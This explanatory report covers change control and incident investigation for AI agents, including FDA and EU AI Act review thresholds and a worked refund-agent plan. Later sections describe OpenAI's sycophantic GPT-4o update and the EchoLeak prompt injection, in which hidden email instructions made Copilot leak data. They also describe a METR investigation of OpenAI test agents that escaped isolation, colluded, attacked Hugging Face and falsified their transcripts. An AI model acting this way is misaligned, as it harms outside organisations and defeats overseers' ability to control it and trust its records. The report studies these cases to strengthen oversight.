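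Publication continued for a while but then seems to have lapsed. Willison (2025) found that xAI had published its mid-July corrections to the prompts as commits on GitHub, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reported in November that the company was still regularly releasing them. By about the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks activity on GitHub, showed no new commit for six months. In April, Willison (2026) had described Anthropic as the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems. xAI may have stopped changing its prompts, but it is much more likely that it stopped publishing the changes.

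Published prompts would have been only a partial check. The Decoder reported that by April 2025 Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. Something else must have altered its answers, perhaps the model itself or its search results.

### Whether approval reduces failures

At Knight and xAI, a missing or evaded review preceded a disaster. Finding out whether approval generally helps also requires studying the changes that went well.

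For its 2021 study *Implementing Technology Change*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms had made in 2019, and supplemented them with questionnaires and workshops. The law firm Simmons & Simmons summarises the main results in *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). About 98.4% of changes caused no incident. The remaining 1.6% amounted to 13,767 incidents, of which 14% affected customers. (13,767 is 1.6% of about 860,000, not of more than a million, so the FCA may have calculated the rate from only part of its data.) Failed changes accounted for 7.4% of customer-facing incidents but 24% of the incidents that firms classed as high severity.

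Change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed. At some firms, the board rejected none all year (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2021). The FCA questioned how effective these boards were as a check, and Kosli, which sells change-tracking software, cites the figures as evidence that the industry's trust in them is misplaced.

The 90% approval rate is weak evidence that the boards were too lenient. The FCA found that major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. If, for illustration, 3% of the major changes that reach a board would cause one, a board that rejected only those changes would approve 97%. By that measure, the real boards may have been too strict. A board that rejects nothing is more concerning. If it considered 200 major changes with a 3% failure rate, the chance that all of them were sound would be less than one in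 400. Neither calculation accounts for the work that people put into a change because they expect awkward questions about it, or for the changes that they withdraw before the meeting.

Emergency changes caused incidents less often than normal changes did, even though they get less scrutiny in advance. The FCA offered two possible explanations that don't imply scrutiny is useless. People may be more careful in an emergency, or an incident may already be open when they make the change. In the second case, staff might well record a botched repair as part of the original incident, and the emergency change would look harmless.

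The study also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from changes. So did firms that released changes often and automated more of the work. These are correlations, and other causes could explain most of them. A firm with modern, well-built systems can release often and will also have fewer incidents. A firm that has just rewritten its approval rules may have done so because its changes were causing many incidents.

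The FCA found that most firms lacked complete visibility of changes that third parties made, which is probably its most relevant finding for agents. Latham & Watkins (2021) advise firms to write clear rights to oversee such changes into their contracts. A large bank may have the bargaining power to get those rights from a model provider, but a shop that signs up on the provider's standard terms does not.

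The other well-known evidence comes from DevOps Research and Assessment, a research programme that has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. (In DevOps, the people who write software also help run it.) The programme's founders, Forsgren, Humble and Kim, reported in their 2018 book *Accelerate* that approval by a manager or board outside the team was correlated with slower releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, delivered software better overall.

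This result doesn't settle whether boards work, though their critics often cite it as if it did. Respondents were describing their own teams and may not know their failure rates precisely. Companies also tend to require outside approval where failures are frequent or expensive. If boards cut failures by a third in systems that would otherwise fail 50% more often than others, the survey would show no correlation even though the boards were working.

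The researchers still recommended that someone who hadn't written a change should review it, and that automated tests should catch what the reviewer missed. Their evidence favours review by a colleague who understands the work over review by a committee that doesn't. A teammate's review is quick and well informed, but it may not satisfy the EU's rule because the teammate may not belong to an independent function. A bank might satisfy both the recommendation and the rule by letting a teammate review the wording and requiring an independent function to approve the tests and the release rules in advance.

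Some firms have tried to automate the decision to approve changes. In the conference talk *Automated Change Management*, Gus Paul (2022) described how the bank Morgan Stanley used data from the development process to score the risk of each change and approve some changes automatically. He reported faster delivery and less risk, but he was describing his own project.

### What failure rates leave out

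Defenders of approval can reply that all of this evidence concerns accidents, while separation of duties also exists to stop misuse. Insider fraud is rare, so a survey of failed changes would include few cases. A fraudulent change may not even count as a failure, because it works as its author intended.

Suppose a dishonest employee at the shop adds a line to the prompt saying that orders delivered to a certain street need no proof of return. A regression test of 2,300 past cases would very likely pass, because few or none would involve that street. The wrong refunds might be too few to show up in the monthly figures. But a colleague who compared the old and new wording would probably spot the line in a minute. Reading the wording helps less with ordinary mistakes, such as the Claude Code fault that Anthropic's reviewers missed, so a reviewer should see the test results as well as the text.

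A reader won't always catch misuse either. An employee who wanted to pay refunds to friends could propose a change that looks as innocent as Reeve's drop-off receipts, and then supply the friends with receipts. But to get approval, the employee would have to give a colleague a false reason in writing, which is a deterrent to anyone who hopes to pass the change off later as a mistake.

Defenders also argue that approval assigns responsibility, because a named person has agreed to the change. This works better with one reviewer than with a board, because if ten people approve 40 changes in an hour, none of them has really vouched for any particular change.

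Boards may be more useful for managing the timing of changes. The FCA suggested that they act less as a check and more as a kind of "flight control". Agents would benefit from some of this. The shop struggled to explain its wrong refunds partly because three changes arrived within a week. It couldn't have stopped the provider from switching models, but it could have delayed the extension until it knew how Reeve's edit was working.

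For prompts, review by one other person looks better than approval by a weekly board. If a team makes 120 edits a year, a colleague who spends ten minutes on each can review them all in 20 hours. A weekly meeting would delay each edit by half a week on average. It would also tempt people to combine several edits into one request, which makes it harder to tell later which edit caused a problem.

A sole trader has nobody else to approve a change. The trader could wait a day and reread the edit, or pay an outside bookkeeper to look at any change that affects money. Neither is true separation of duties, and a hard limit in the payment system on how much the agent can pay out would probably protect the trader better.

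## When a change is large enough to need fresh review

If the refund shop made 120 prompt edits a year and ran a full £230 comparison for each, testing would cost £27,600 a year, about twice what the shop would lose if wrong refunds doubled and stayed doubled. Regulators of medical devices and AI systems face the same problem on a larger scale. They divide changes into those a company can handle under its ordinary procedures and those that need a fresh review.

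### The FDA's test

Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns this into questions for the maker to ask about each change:

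- Does it only strengthen cybersecurity, or only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, a new submission is probably unnecessary.
- Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the existing safeguards don't control, or call for a new safeguard against such harm? If so, the maker probably needs one.
- Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance on which the intended use depends? Again, the maker probably needs one.

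If no question leads to a submission, the maker files its reasoning and goes ahead, though it must still validate the change.

The maker has to submit any change that could significantly affect safety, even if every test goes well. If it decides not to submit a change and a test then gives an unexpected result, it has to reconsider that decision. The rule also covers improvements, so a maker that changes its software to prevent a known injury will probably need a new submission.

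Neither the number of edited lines nor the name given to a change determines whether it needs fresh review. The FDA treats a patch, a bug fix and a "tweak" alike as design changes. It also warns that changes to loosely structured code are more likely to have effects elsewhere. Prompts are especially exposed to this risk because they have no internal boundaries.

Makers apply the test themselves, and the agency admits that it and the makers have sometimes interpreted "significant" differently. A maker that wants to avoid the delay of a submission has a reason to judge its change insignificant. Because the maker's reasoning is written down, an inspector can challenge it later.

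### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or score people for credit. Before releasing one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, risk management and human oversight. A substantially modified system legally counts as a new one and needs a new assessment.

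*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains how Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. It is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Schnurr's account of the law is careful, but he wrote the paper for a think tank project that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from a high threshold for substantial modification.

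The Act is less clear than the FDA about whether a possible effect is enough to require fresh review. Its definition covers a change that affects compliance, but the European Commission's *Recital 128*, in the preamble, refers to a change that "may affect" it. Under the definition, a provider could test an edit, find that the system still complies and conclude that the edit was never substantial, whereas under the recital's wording it would need a new assessment to be sure. The recital's examples, a change of operating system and a change of software architecture, give little guidance on prompt edits.

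Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr uses to interpret the Act, a company doing a new assessment can skip tests on anything the modification didn't affect. This saves a lot of work on a machine with separate parts, but much less on an agent, because its developers can rarely be sure that a change left any part of its behavior unaffected.

The phrase "foresee or plan" gives providers considerable freedom. Schnurr imagines a vendor that replaces the model in a hiring system with a newer one, changing the system's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification may depend on how broadly the vendor wrote its first assessment, which he calls a strategic choice. The 2024 wording of the European Commission's *Article 43* lets providers of most listed high-risk systems, apart from biometric ones, carry out the assessment without an outside body. A vendor could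 therefore "foresee" nearly every later change in a document that no outsider has to approve beforehand.

An explicit exception also covers systems that keep learning after release: changes to them don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them. An employee rewriting a prompt isn't clearly a case of a system that "continues to learn", so a provider that expects prompt edits would do better to plan for them in the initial assessment.

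| | FDA, software in a device | EU AI Act, high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers fresh review | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use | An unplanned change that affects compliance or modifies the intended purpose |
| Point of comparison | The device as last cleared | The system as the provider assessed it |
| Who decides first | The maker | The provider, or whoever makes the change |
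| What follows | A new submission, and no sales of the changed device until the FDA clears it | A new conformity assessment, which most providers can do themselves |
| How to plan ahead | A plan that the FDA authorises | Changes covered in the initial assessment |

None of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties applies yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the first amendments to the Act to 27 July 2026. They moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes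 the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were slow to set up their part of the system.

Older systems have a separate threshold. Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes*, written while the amendments were still a proposal, explains that high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start will mostly stay exempt until someone makes significant changes to their design. This gives vendors a reason to release before the deadline and then to keep later changes small or describe them as small.

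The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, but according to Schnurr, its AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. He wants those to list changes that do and don't count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical device software already does.

### Whether a prompt can turn a deployer into a provider

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview does not list paying refunds as a high-risk use, so Dana Reeve could rewrite the shop's whole prompt without a conformity assessment, but only while the agent handles only refunds.

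If a manager adds a line telling the agent to note who packed each damaged item and recommend which warehouse workers should get fewer shifts, the agent now helps to manage workers, which is a listed use. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider and takes on a provider's duties, and adding one sentence to a prompt could be enough to do this. Schnurr reaches the same conclusion about a company that builds a CV-ranking tool by sending a prompt template to a general-purpose AI system.

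The shop might reply that the agent only does preparatory work for a manager who makes the decision. The Act lets providers treat some preparatory systems as not high-risk if they pose no significant risk of harm. But the shop would have to document that judgement, and the authorities could reject it.

Adding a tool that prints return labels wouldn't make a refund agent high-risk, because the agent's purpose stays the same. But if a deployer adds a tool to an agent that is already high-risk, this may be a substantial modification, which would make the deployer the provider in law. Schnurr lists external tools, additional data sources and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities" among the changes that may affect compliance. He leaves open whether adjusting scores and cut-offs through the vendor's own settings screen counts as a modification. If it does, many companies will become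 providers by using a product as its vendor intended.

The original provider then loses that status for the modified system but has to help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But Article 25 exempts the original provider from helping if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A deployer could therefore acquire all the duties of a provider by editing a prompt and have no right under that paragraph of the article to the documents it needs to fulfil them. It should read the vendor's terms before changing what the agent is for.

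*Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, datalawgy's summary of the draft guidelines, explains that a vendor can't rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its examples or marketing promote them.

Becoming the provider of the underlying model is much harder. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a Commission threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Editing a prompt involves no training, so it would not reach that threshold.

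Article 25 assumes that a person changes a system's purpose, and that assumption fits agents badly. Schnurr describes a general-purpose agent that has access to a company's systems and takes on high-risk work while pursuing a broader goal, although nobody deployed it for that work. He thinks the Commission should clarify who is responsible. A company can avoid much of this problem by limiting the agent's tools and data.

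### Approving changes in advance

Makers of AI-enabled devices often expect to retrain their models, and a new submission for each retraining would be slow. US law therefore lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) recommends that a plan have three parts.

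Suppose a company makes a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. In the description of modifications, the company lists the exact changes it intends to make, such as retraining the model on images from two more makes of scanner. In the modification protocol, it explains how it will collect the images, train and test the new model, and release it. It also sets the results the model must achieve, such as finding at least 90% of strokes on each make of scanner. In the impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

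In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous version of the guidance, officials explained how a maker uses the plan. Before each change, the maker checks that the plan describes the change and that it has followed the plan's methods and met its performance criteria. If so, it documents the change and releases it without a new submission. If the retrained stroke model finds only 89% of strokes, the change falls outside the plan, even though the plan mentions retraining. The maker must then apply the ordinary test, which will usually lead to a new submission because plans contain only changes that would otherwise need one.

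The plan is optional and belongs to one authorised version of the device. If the maker makes a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, it needs a new submission and must establish the plan again. Amending the plan usually needs a submission too, because otherwise a maker could authorise almost any change by first widening the plan. A company seeking to show that its new device is equivalent to the stroke program must compare it with the program as it was before any planned changes, so that one maker's planned changes don't become the starting point for another's.

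The main advantage over the AI Act's exception is that the FDA reads the plan before anyone relies on it. Recall figures alone would be poor evidence of whether the plans make devices safer, because makers that can write a precise plan probably test more carefully anyway.

### A plan for the refund agent

No regulator would review the refund shop's plan, so the owner should approve it, not Reeve or anyone else who edits the prompt. The plan below uses a full test on 2,300 past cases and a set of limit cases, which are requests just outside a limit in the prompt, such as a refund request two days after the deadline. If the prompt contains ten limits and the shop writes 20 cases for each, running all 200 costs £10 at 5p a run.

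| Planned change | What the plan allows | Test before release | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | Clearer text, with the same refunds, proof and limits | Limit cases | Same day; full test once a month |
| Accepting new proof of return | One more kind of document, for refunds up to £20 | Limit cases, full test, and an hour with an employee playing a dishonest customer | Half of customers at first |
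| Updating the extension | Fixes and better sorting; no new permissions or network access | Comparison of the packages, limit cases and full test | One day's trial; shop keeps the old package |
| Changing the model | A newer fixed version from the same provider | Limit cases and full test | Before the old version retires |

A new version passes the full test if it gets no more than 32 of the 2,300 cases wrong. The old agent's error rate was 1%, so an equally good version would make about 23 mistakes and pass about 97% of the time. A version with a 2% error rate would make about 46 and pass about 2% of the time. Because the shop compares the result with a fixed number, it only has to run the new version, which costs £115. Checking 120 rewordings and running 12 monthly full tests would cost about £2,600 a year, less than a tenth of the cost of testing every edit fully. Each larger change would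 add £125.

The impact assessment has to consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the average. If a fifth of the shop's 100 daily customers sent false receipts, the £20 cap would limit the loss to £400 a day. The shop should leave a week between planned changes so that it can tell their effects apart. If two changes have to go live together, it should run the full test on that exact combination.

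Under this plan Reeve could still have accepted drop-off receipts on 3 March, but only for small refunds and after many more than five trials. The extension could not have updated itself. The plan can't cover the model switch of 9 March unless the shop replaces the alias with a fixed version. New tools, higher refund limits and access to new data fall outside the plan, so the owner would give each a fresh review.

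### Small changes that add up

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. This was an update to the model itself, made through further training, and not a prompt edit. (OpenAI did edit the system prompt on the night of 27 April, as a quick partial remedy while it prepared to restore the old model.)

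In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

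OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

"May have" is appropriately cautious, because OpenAI didn't publish a test of every combination of the changes. But the case is good evidence that reviewing each part of an update separately isn't enough. The FDA tells device makers to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. OpenAI did test the combined model, but it missed the problem because none of the evaluations it used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Testing changes together helps only if reviewers measure the relevant behavior or take testers' unease seriously.

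Changes can also accumulate over months, like the five prompt edits that each add 0.2 percentage points to the wrong-refund rate. The shop could run each version on 2,300 fresh cases and test at the 5% level whether it is worse than its predecessor. If that were the only check, all five edits would pass nearly half the time. With the fixed limit of 32 mistakes, all five would pass less than one time in a thousand. The first would probably pass, but the third would fail about three times in four, because the error rate would by then be 1.6%.

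The FDA's test includes the same protection. A manufacturer may make many changes without a new submission, but each time it has to compare the device with the version the FDA last cleared, and submit once the cumulative effect is large enough to require it. This works only if the standard stays fixed. If the shop's owner gets used to 1.4% and raises the limit to match, the next five edits will be judged against the higher limit.

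The AI Act is less clear about a series of small updates. Its definition of substantial modification refers to "a change", and each update may leave compliance intact on its own. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether such updates have together become a substantial modification, provided the benefit justifies the extra work. The review seems clearly worthwhile for an agent that someone edits every three days, since the monthly test in the shop's plan costs £115.

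The problem is hardest when several companies are involved. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its ratings become more accurate. The second system has not changed, but it now receives ratings unlike those its maker tested it on, so it may miss patients who are getting worse.

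The refund shop's model relies on its extension in the same way, because it acts on the complaint types the extension assigns. The extension's maker could improve how it sorts complaints, test the change honestly and still cause wrong refunds. No one else uses this combination, so only the shop can test it.

### Sorting changes by their effect

The FDA's questions concern clinical harm and the EU's concern legal compliance, so neither set would help an employee much in deciding whether someone else should review an edit. A simpler scheme would sort changes by what they let the agent do.

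| Effect | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| New power to act | A tool that issues vouchers | Full test and the owner's approval |
| Wider data access | Permission to read every customer's past orders | Test for leaks and the owner's approval |
| Weaker limits | Less proof for a refund | Full test and approval by a second person |
| Wording only | A friendlier greeting | Record and limit cases |

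This approach focuses review where an error would do the most harm, and it treats changes to a prompt and a settings file alike if they have the same effect. A release program can enforce part of it by comparing the agent's tools, permissions and data connections before and after a change, and rejecting the label "wording only" if any of them has expanded.

The shop's three changes in March are a harder test of the scheme. Reeve would probably have classed her edit as wording, but it weakened a limit by giving customers a second way to qualify for a refund, so it needed a full test and a second reader. The scheme works here if someone other than the edit's author applies it.

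To classify the extension's update, the shop would have to compare the old and new packages. Even a better sorting method can weaken a limit indirectly if it moves complaints into a type for which the agent asks for less proof. Until someone has made that comparison, the safest course is to treat an update as adding a new power to act, as the line added to postmark-mcp did.

The model switch doesn't fit any of the existing classes of change. The agent gained no tools or data, and its prompt contained the same limits, but the new model may follow those limits differently. Model replacements need their own class, with a full test every time.

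The scheme's worst weakness is in the bottom row. Suppose an employee tidying up the prompt deletes "only" from the line "Refund only the returned item". A colleague may well think the meaning is unchanged, but the new line no longer tells the agent not to refund the rest of the order. Similarly, changing "an order number and a photo" to "an order number or a photo" halves the proof required. Neither edit looks like a change of policy, and the release program would find no new tool or permission.

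A change's class decides how much testing it gets, but nobody knows the effect of an edit until they have tested it. The FDA first judges a change by what it could do, then reopens the decision if a test produces a surprise. The shop can do the same by running the limit cases on every prompt edit, including those that everyone agrees only change the wording. A missing limit tends to have a large effect on the cases it used to exclude, so a few runs can reveal it. If the edited agent breaks the rule in one in five of its limit cases, 20 runs will expose at least one failure about 99% of the time. Any failure should move the edit up to "weaker limits" until someone has explained it.

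Limit cases protect only the limits someone has listed. If no one wrote a case in which a customer returns one item and asks for a refund on three, a prompt with "only" deleted will pass. So the person who adds a limit to the prompt should write its cases at the same time, while they still remember the reason for it.

Changes in different rows can also combine. Reading customers' past orders may be acceptable for an agent that can only pay refunds, and sending email may be acceptable for an agent that sees one order at a time, but an agent that can do both can send one customer's history to another. The shop should therefore use the whole manifest, not just the edited line, to choose the class based on everything the agent could do after the change.

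## What investigators need to reconstruct an incident

Suppose the shop discovers that the agent's £38 refund of 3 March relied on a drop-off receipt for a different parcel. Dana Reeve's new line had allowed the agent to accept receipts. The courier's tracking was running days late, so the agent had nothing to check the receipt against. The agent may also have overlooked the parcel number in the photo, or read it and paid anyway. All three can be true at once, and each needs a different fix.

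### Causes and the records that reveal them

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents involving AI agents into three groups. The approach comes from fields such as aviation, where investigators follow a chain of causes from an organisation's habits down to one person's slip.

- System factors are choices in an agent's design and development that stay the same across its uses, such as its training, its system prompt and its surrounding code. Reeve's line is a system factor.
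- Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular use, such as a vague request, a tool that isn't working or a web page that contains malicious instructions. The late tracking is a contextual factor.
- Cognitive errors are faults in what the agent visibly did. It may have missed something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out its choice badly. Overlooking the parcel number would be a failure of observation, while reading it and paying anyway would be a failure of decision-making.

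Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, and they arise from system and contextual factors. Despite the name, Ezell and colleagues don't assume that an agent thinks as a person does. They also accept that the groups overlap, and advise investigators to put a factor where it best helps them find a fix.

Each group of causes needs its own evidence.

| Records | What they include | Causes they help to identify |
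|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside information, reasoning text, actions and their times | All three groups |
| System documentation and access | Change logs, settings, exact versions, access to the model | Mainly system factors; versions, settings and access also allow a rerun |
| Tool information | Each tool's version, powers, instructions, errors and state before and after use | Contextual factors |

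In this scheme, change logs cover new versions of the model, the surrounding code and other parts of the system, and are used only for system factors. That is too narrow for the refund shop, because its complaint-sorting extension is a tool, so the update of 5 March counts as a contextual factor and the logs leave it out. The framework asks for each tool's version at the time of the incident, but a record that version 2.4 was running on 12 March doesn't show that version 2.3 was running on 4 March. Investigators need a history of changes to tools as much as to prompts.

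Ezell and colleagues argue that a company's incident report should name the exact model and system version and the tools involved, and include logs edited to remove private information. They say the company should also keep the complete logs, documentation and change logs, and give them to investigators on request. The main public databases of AI incidents, they note, rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, which rarely include any of these details.

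Their worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Security researchers reported the vulnerability in 2025, and Microsoft then fixed it.

The public information includes a cause of each kind, but none in detail. The code around Copilot neither filtered out the malicious email nor blocked the harmful output, but outsiders don't know how those filters worked. The attacker's text was in an inbox that Copilot could read, but nobody has described well which other emails would have had the same effect. Copilot either failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or distinguished them and complied anyway.

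Those last two possibilities call for different repairs. If the model couldn't identify the commands as outside text, Microsoft could mark such text more clearly. If it identified them and followed them anyway, clearer marking might achieve little. To tell which happened, an investigator would want the email as the model received it, the prompts and outputs at each step, and the model's reasoning text. Judging the repair also requires a change log for Copilot's defences. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether the patch stopped the whole class of attack or only the emails the researchers had sent.

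Ezell and colleagues had only public information about EchoLeak, so they could identify which evidence was missing but not prove that the full records would have settled the question. Reasoning text in particular may be of limited help, because it doesn't always include what influenced the model.

### What survives on the agent's own computer

Gruber and Hilgert tested which records a real agent leaves behind. They installed the personal assistant OpenClaw on a virtual computer and gave it a series of tasks. After each task, they copied the entire disk, then compared successive copies to find every file the task had created, changed, renamed or deleted.

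OpenClaw keeps much of the evidence. Its session transcripts contain the user's messages, each tool call with its details and result, and any reasoning text the provider sent. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript. OpenClaw's last backup before an incident is a fair guide to the main settings in force at the time.

OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs once they are more than 24 hours old. In the experiments, some of these logs listed the tools that the program had offered to the model in a given run. An investigator who arrives two days later can still learn from the transcript which tools the agent used, but may be unable to establish which others it could have used, and therefore whether it passed over a safer option.

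OpenClaw also doesn't store the full text that it gives to the model. It rebuilds this text from the system prompt, memory, persona files and conversation, several of which keep changing. Investigators can sometimes work out what the text was from the transcript, which includes edits the agent made to memory files with its own tools but not edits the owner made in a text editor.

The stored reasoning is also incomplete. OpenClaw saves what the model's provider returns, and the providers of Claude and Gemini return summaries, sometimes with an encrypted version that the user can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one Gemini model informative, but they are still not the model's full reasoning.

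Gruber and Hilgert examined one version of one program on one operating system, and they didn't check how long the traces last in ordinary use. Other agents may keep more or less information. But anyone who controls the surrounding code can easily close the most serious gap they found, since that code has the full text of each request when it sends it. If the refund shop's agent makes five requests of 40,000 characters to the model in each of 100 cases a day, saving every request would take about 20 megabytes a day, or a little over 7 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

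### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, covers a much larger incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

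OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for a total of six days. They received a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, but gaps remained. Few outside investigators of a customer's agent could expect even this much access, because in this case one company had built the models, run the test and kept the logs.

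The team needed to know whether its transcripts were complete. For the first two visits it had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check their coverage, the team took a random sample of the agents' messages and looked for the agents that had written them. It matched only three of 15 messages about the attack to an agent, and a more detailed search by OpenAI raised that to six. OpenAI then supplied a broader set, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. With this set, the team traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had written them, and six more to a likely author.

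The larger set changed the findings as well as the coverage. The team did not learn until its third visit that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. The team could measure its coverage because it could check the transcripts against an independent record, the messages. With the transcripts alone, it would have had no good way to tell that most of the relevant activity was missing.

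The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct them. When hundreds of agents are passing ideas to one another, investigators need the order of events to tell which agent proposed an idea and which ones copied it. The team estimated the missing times and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved, so the sequence in the report is probably right in outline but less reliable in detail.

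The team also couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted this internal research model after the incident, and said that its own researchers had no access either. This may well have been a sensible security measure, but it meant the team couldn't test what the model would have done under slightly different conditions.

Finally, there was far too much for the team to read, as a single transcript often ran to many millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The team gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the team took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets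 of transcripts. Their summaries also tended to reflect the outlook of the agent they described, which made some malicious acts seem milder than they were.

GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but couldn't rule them out. It would have been useful to check at least a sample with a model from another company. The investigators could not realistically have worked without AI, because three people could not have read the material in six days, or even six months.

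### The terms of the investigation

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, including which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the investigation covered contextual factors and cognitive errors fairly well but left most of the system factors to OpenAI.

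OpenAI's own report, published the same day, is also incomplete because it omits the specific prompt that researchers had given the agents, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. If a shop investigated its wrong refunds but left the prompt out of its report, the report would not explain much.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's text, except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes a removal.

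Critics objected to most of these terms. They thought three people were far too few, and saw no good reason to limit the work to about a week of activity when the agents had misbehaved before and after it. Some disliked using a participating model to read the logs, which would fail badly if the models really were covering for one another. Others said an investigation should not be called independent if the company under investigation can redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. One proposed remedy was a law giving outsiders the kind of access American transport accident investigators have.

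METR took a kinder view. It thanked OpenAI for its openness, called the exercise an excellent precedent, and noted that OpenAI had invited the team back twice, each time with more data or more help. But METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from letting investigators in had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions.

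The critics are right about independence, and METR's admission supports them, but that doesn't make the findings wrong. METR published the weaknesses of its own evidence in unusual detail, including the failure of its first set of transcripts, which it would hardly have done if it had written the report mainly to please OpenAI. The bigger problem with the terms is that they kept anyone outside OpenAI from asking some questions at all.

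A month earlier, METR had set out what a full investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. METR expected this to take weeks or months. At OpenAI it got the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts. It has since signed an initial eight-week agreement with Anthropic that covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

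### Finding the incident in the first place

Investigators need records that last until someone discovers the incident. The attack by OpenAI's agents peaked between 11 and 13 July, and according to Forlini the company found evidence of its own involvement on 20 July. If its only records had been logs that expire after 24 hours, it would have had nothing left to examine.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a week is quick. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its internal cybersecurity tests for cases where a model had reached the internet from a misconfigured test environment. It began the search on 23 July 2026 and had identified three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

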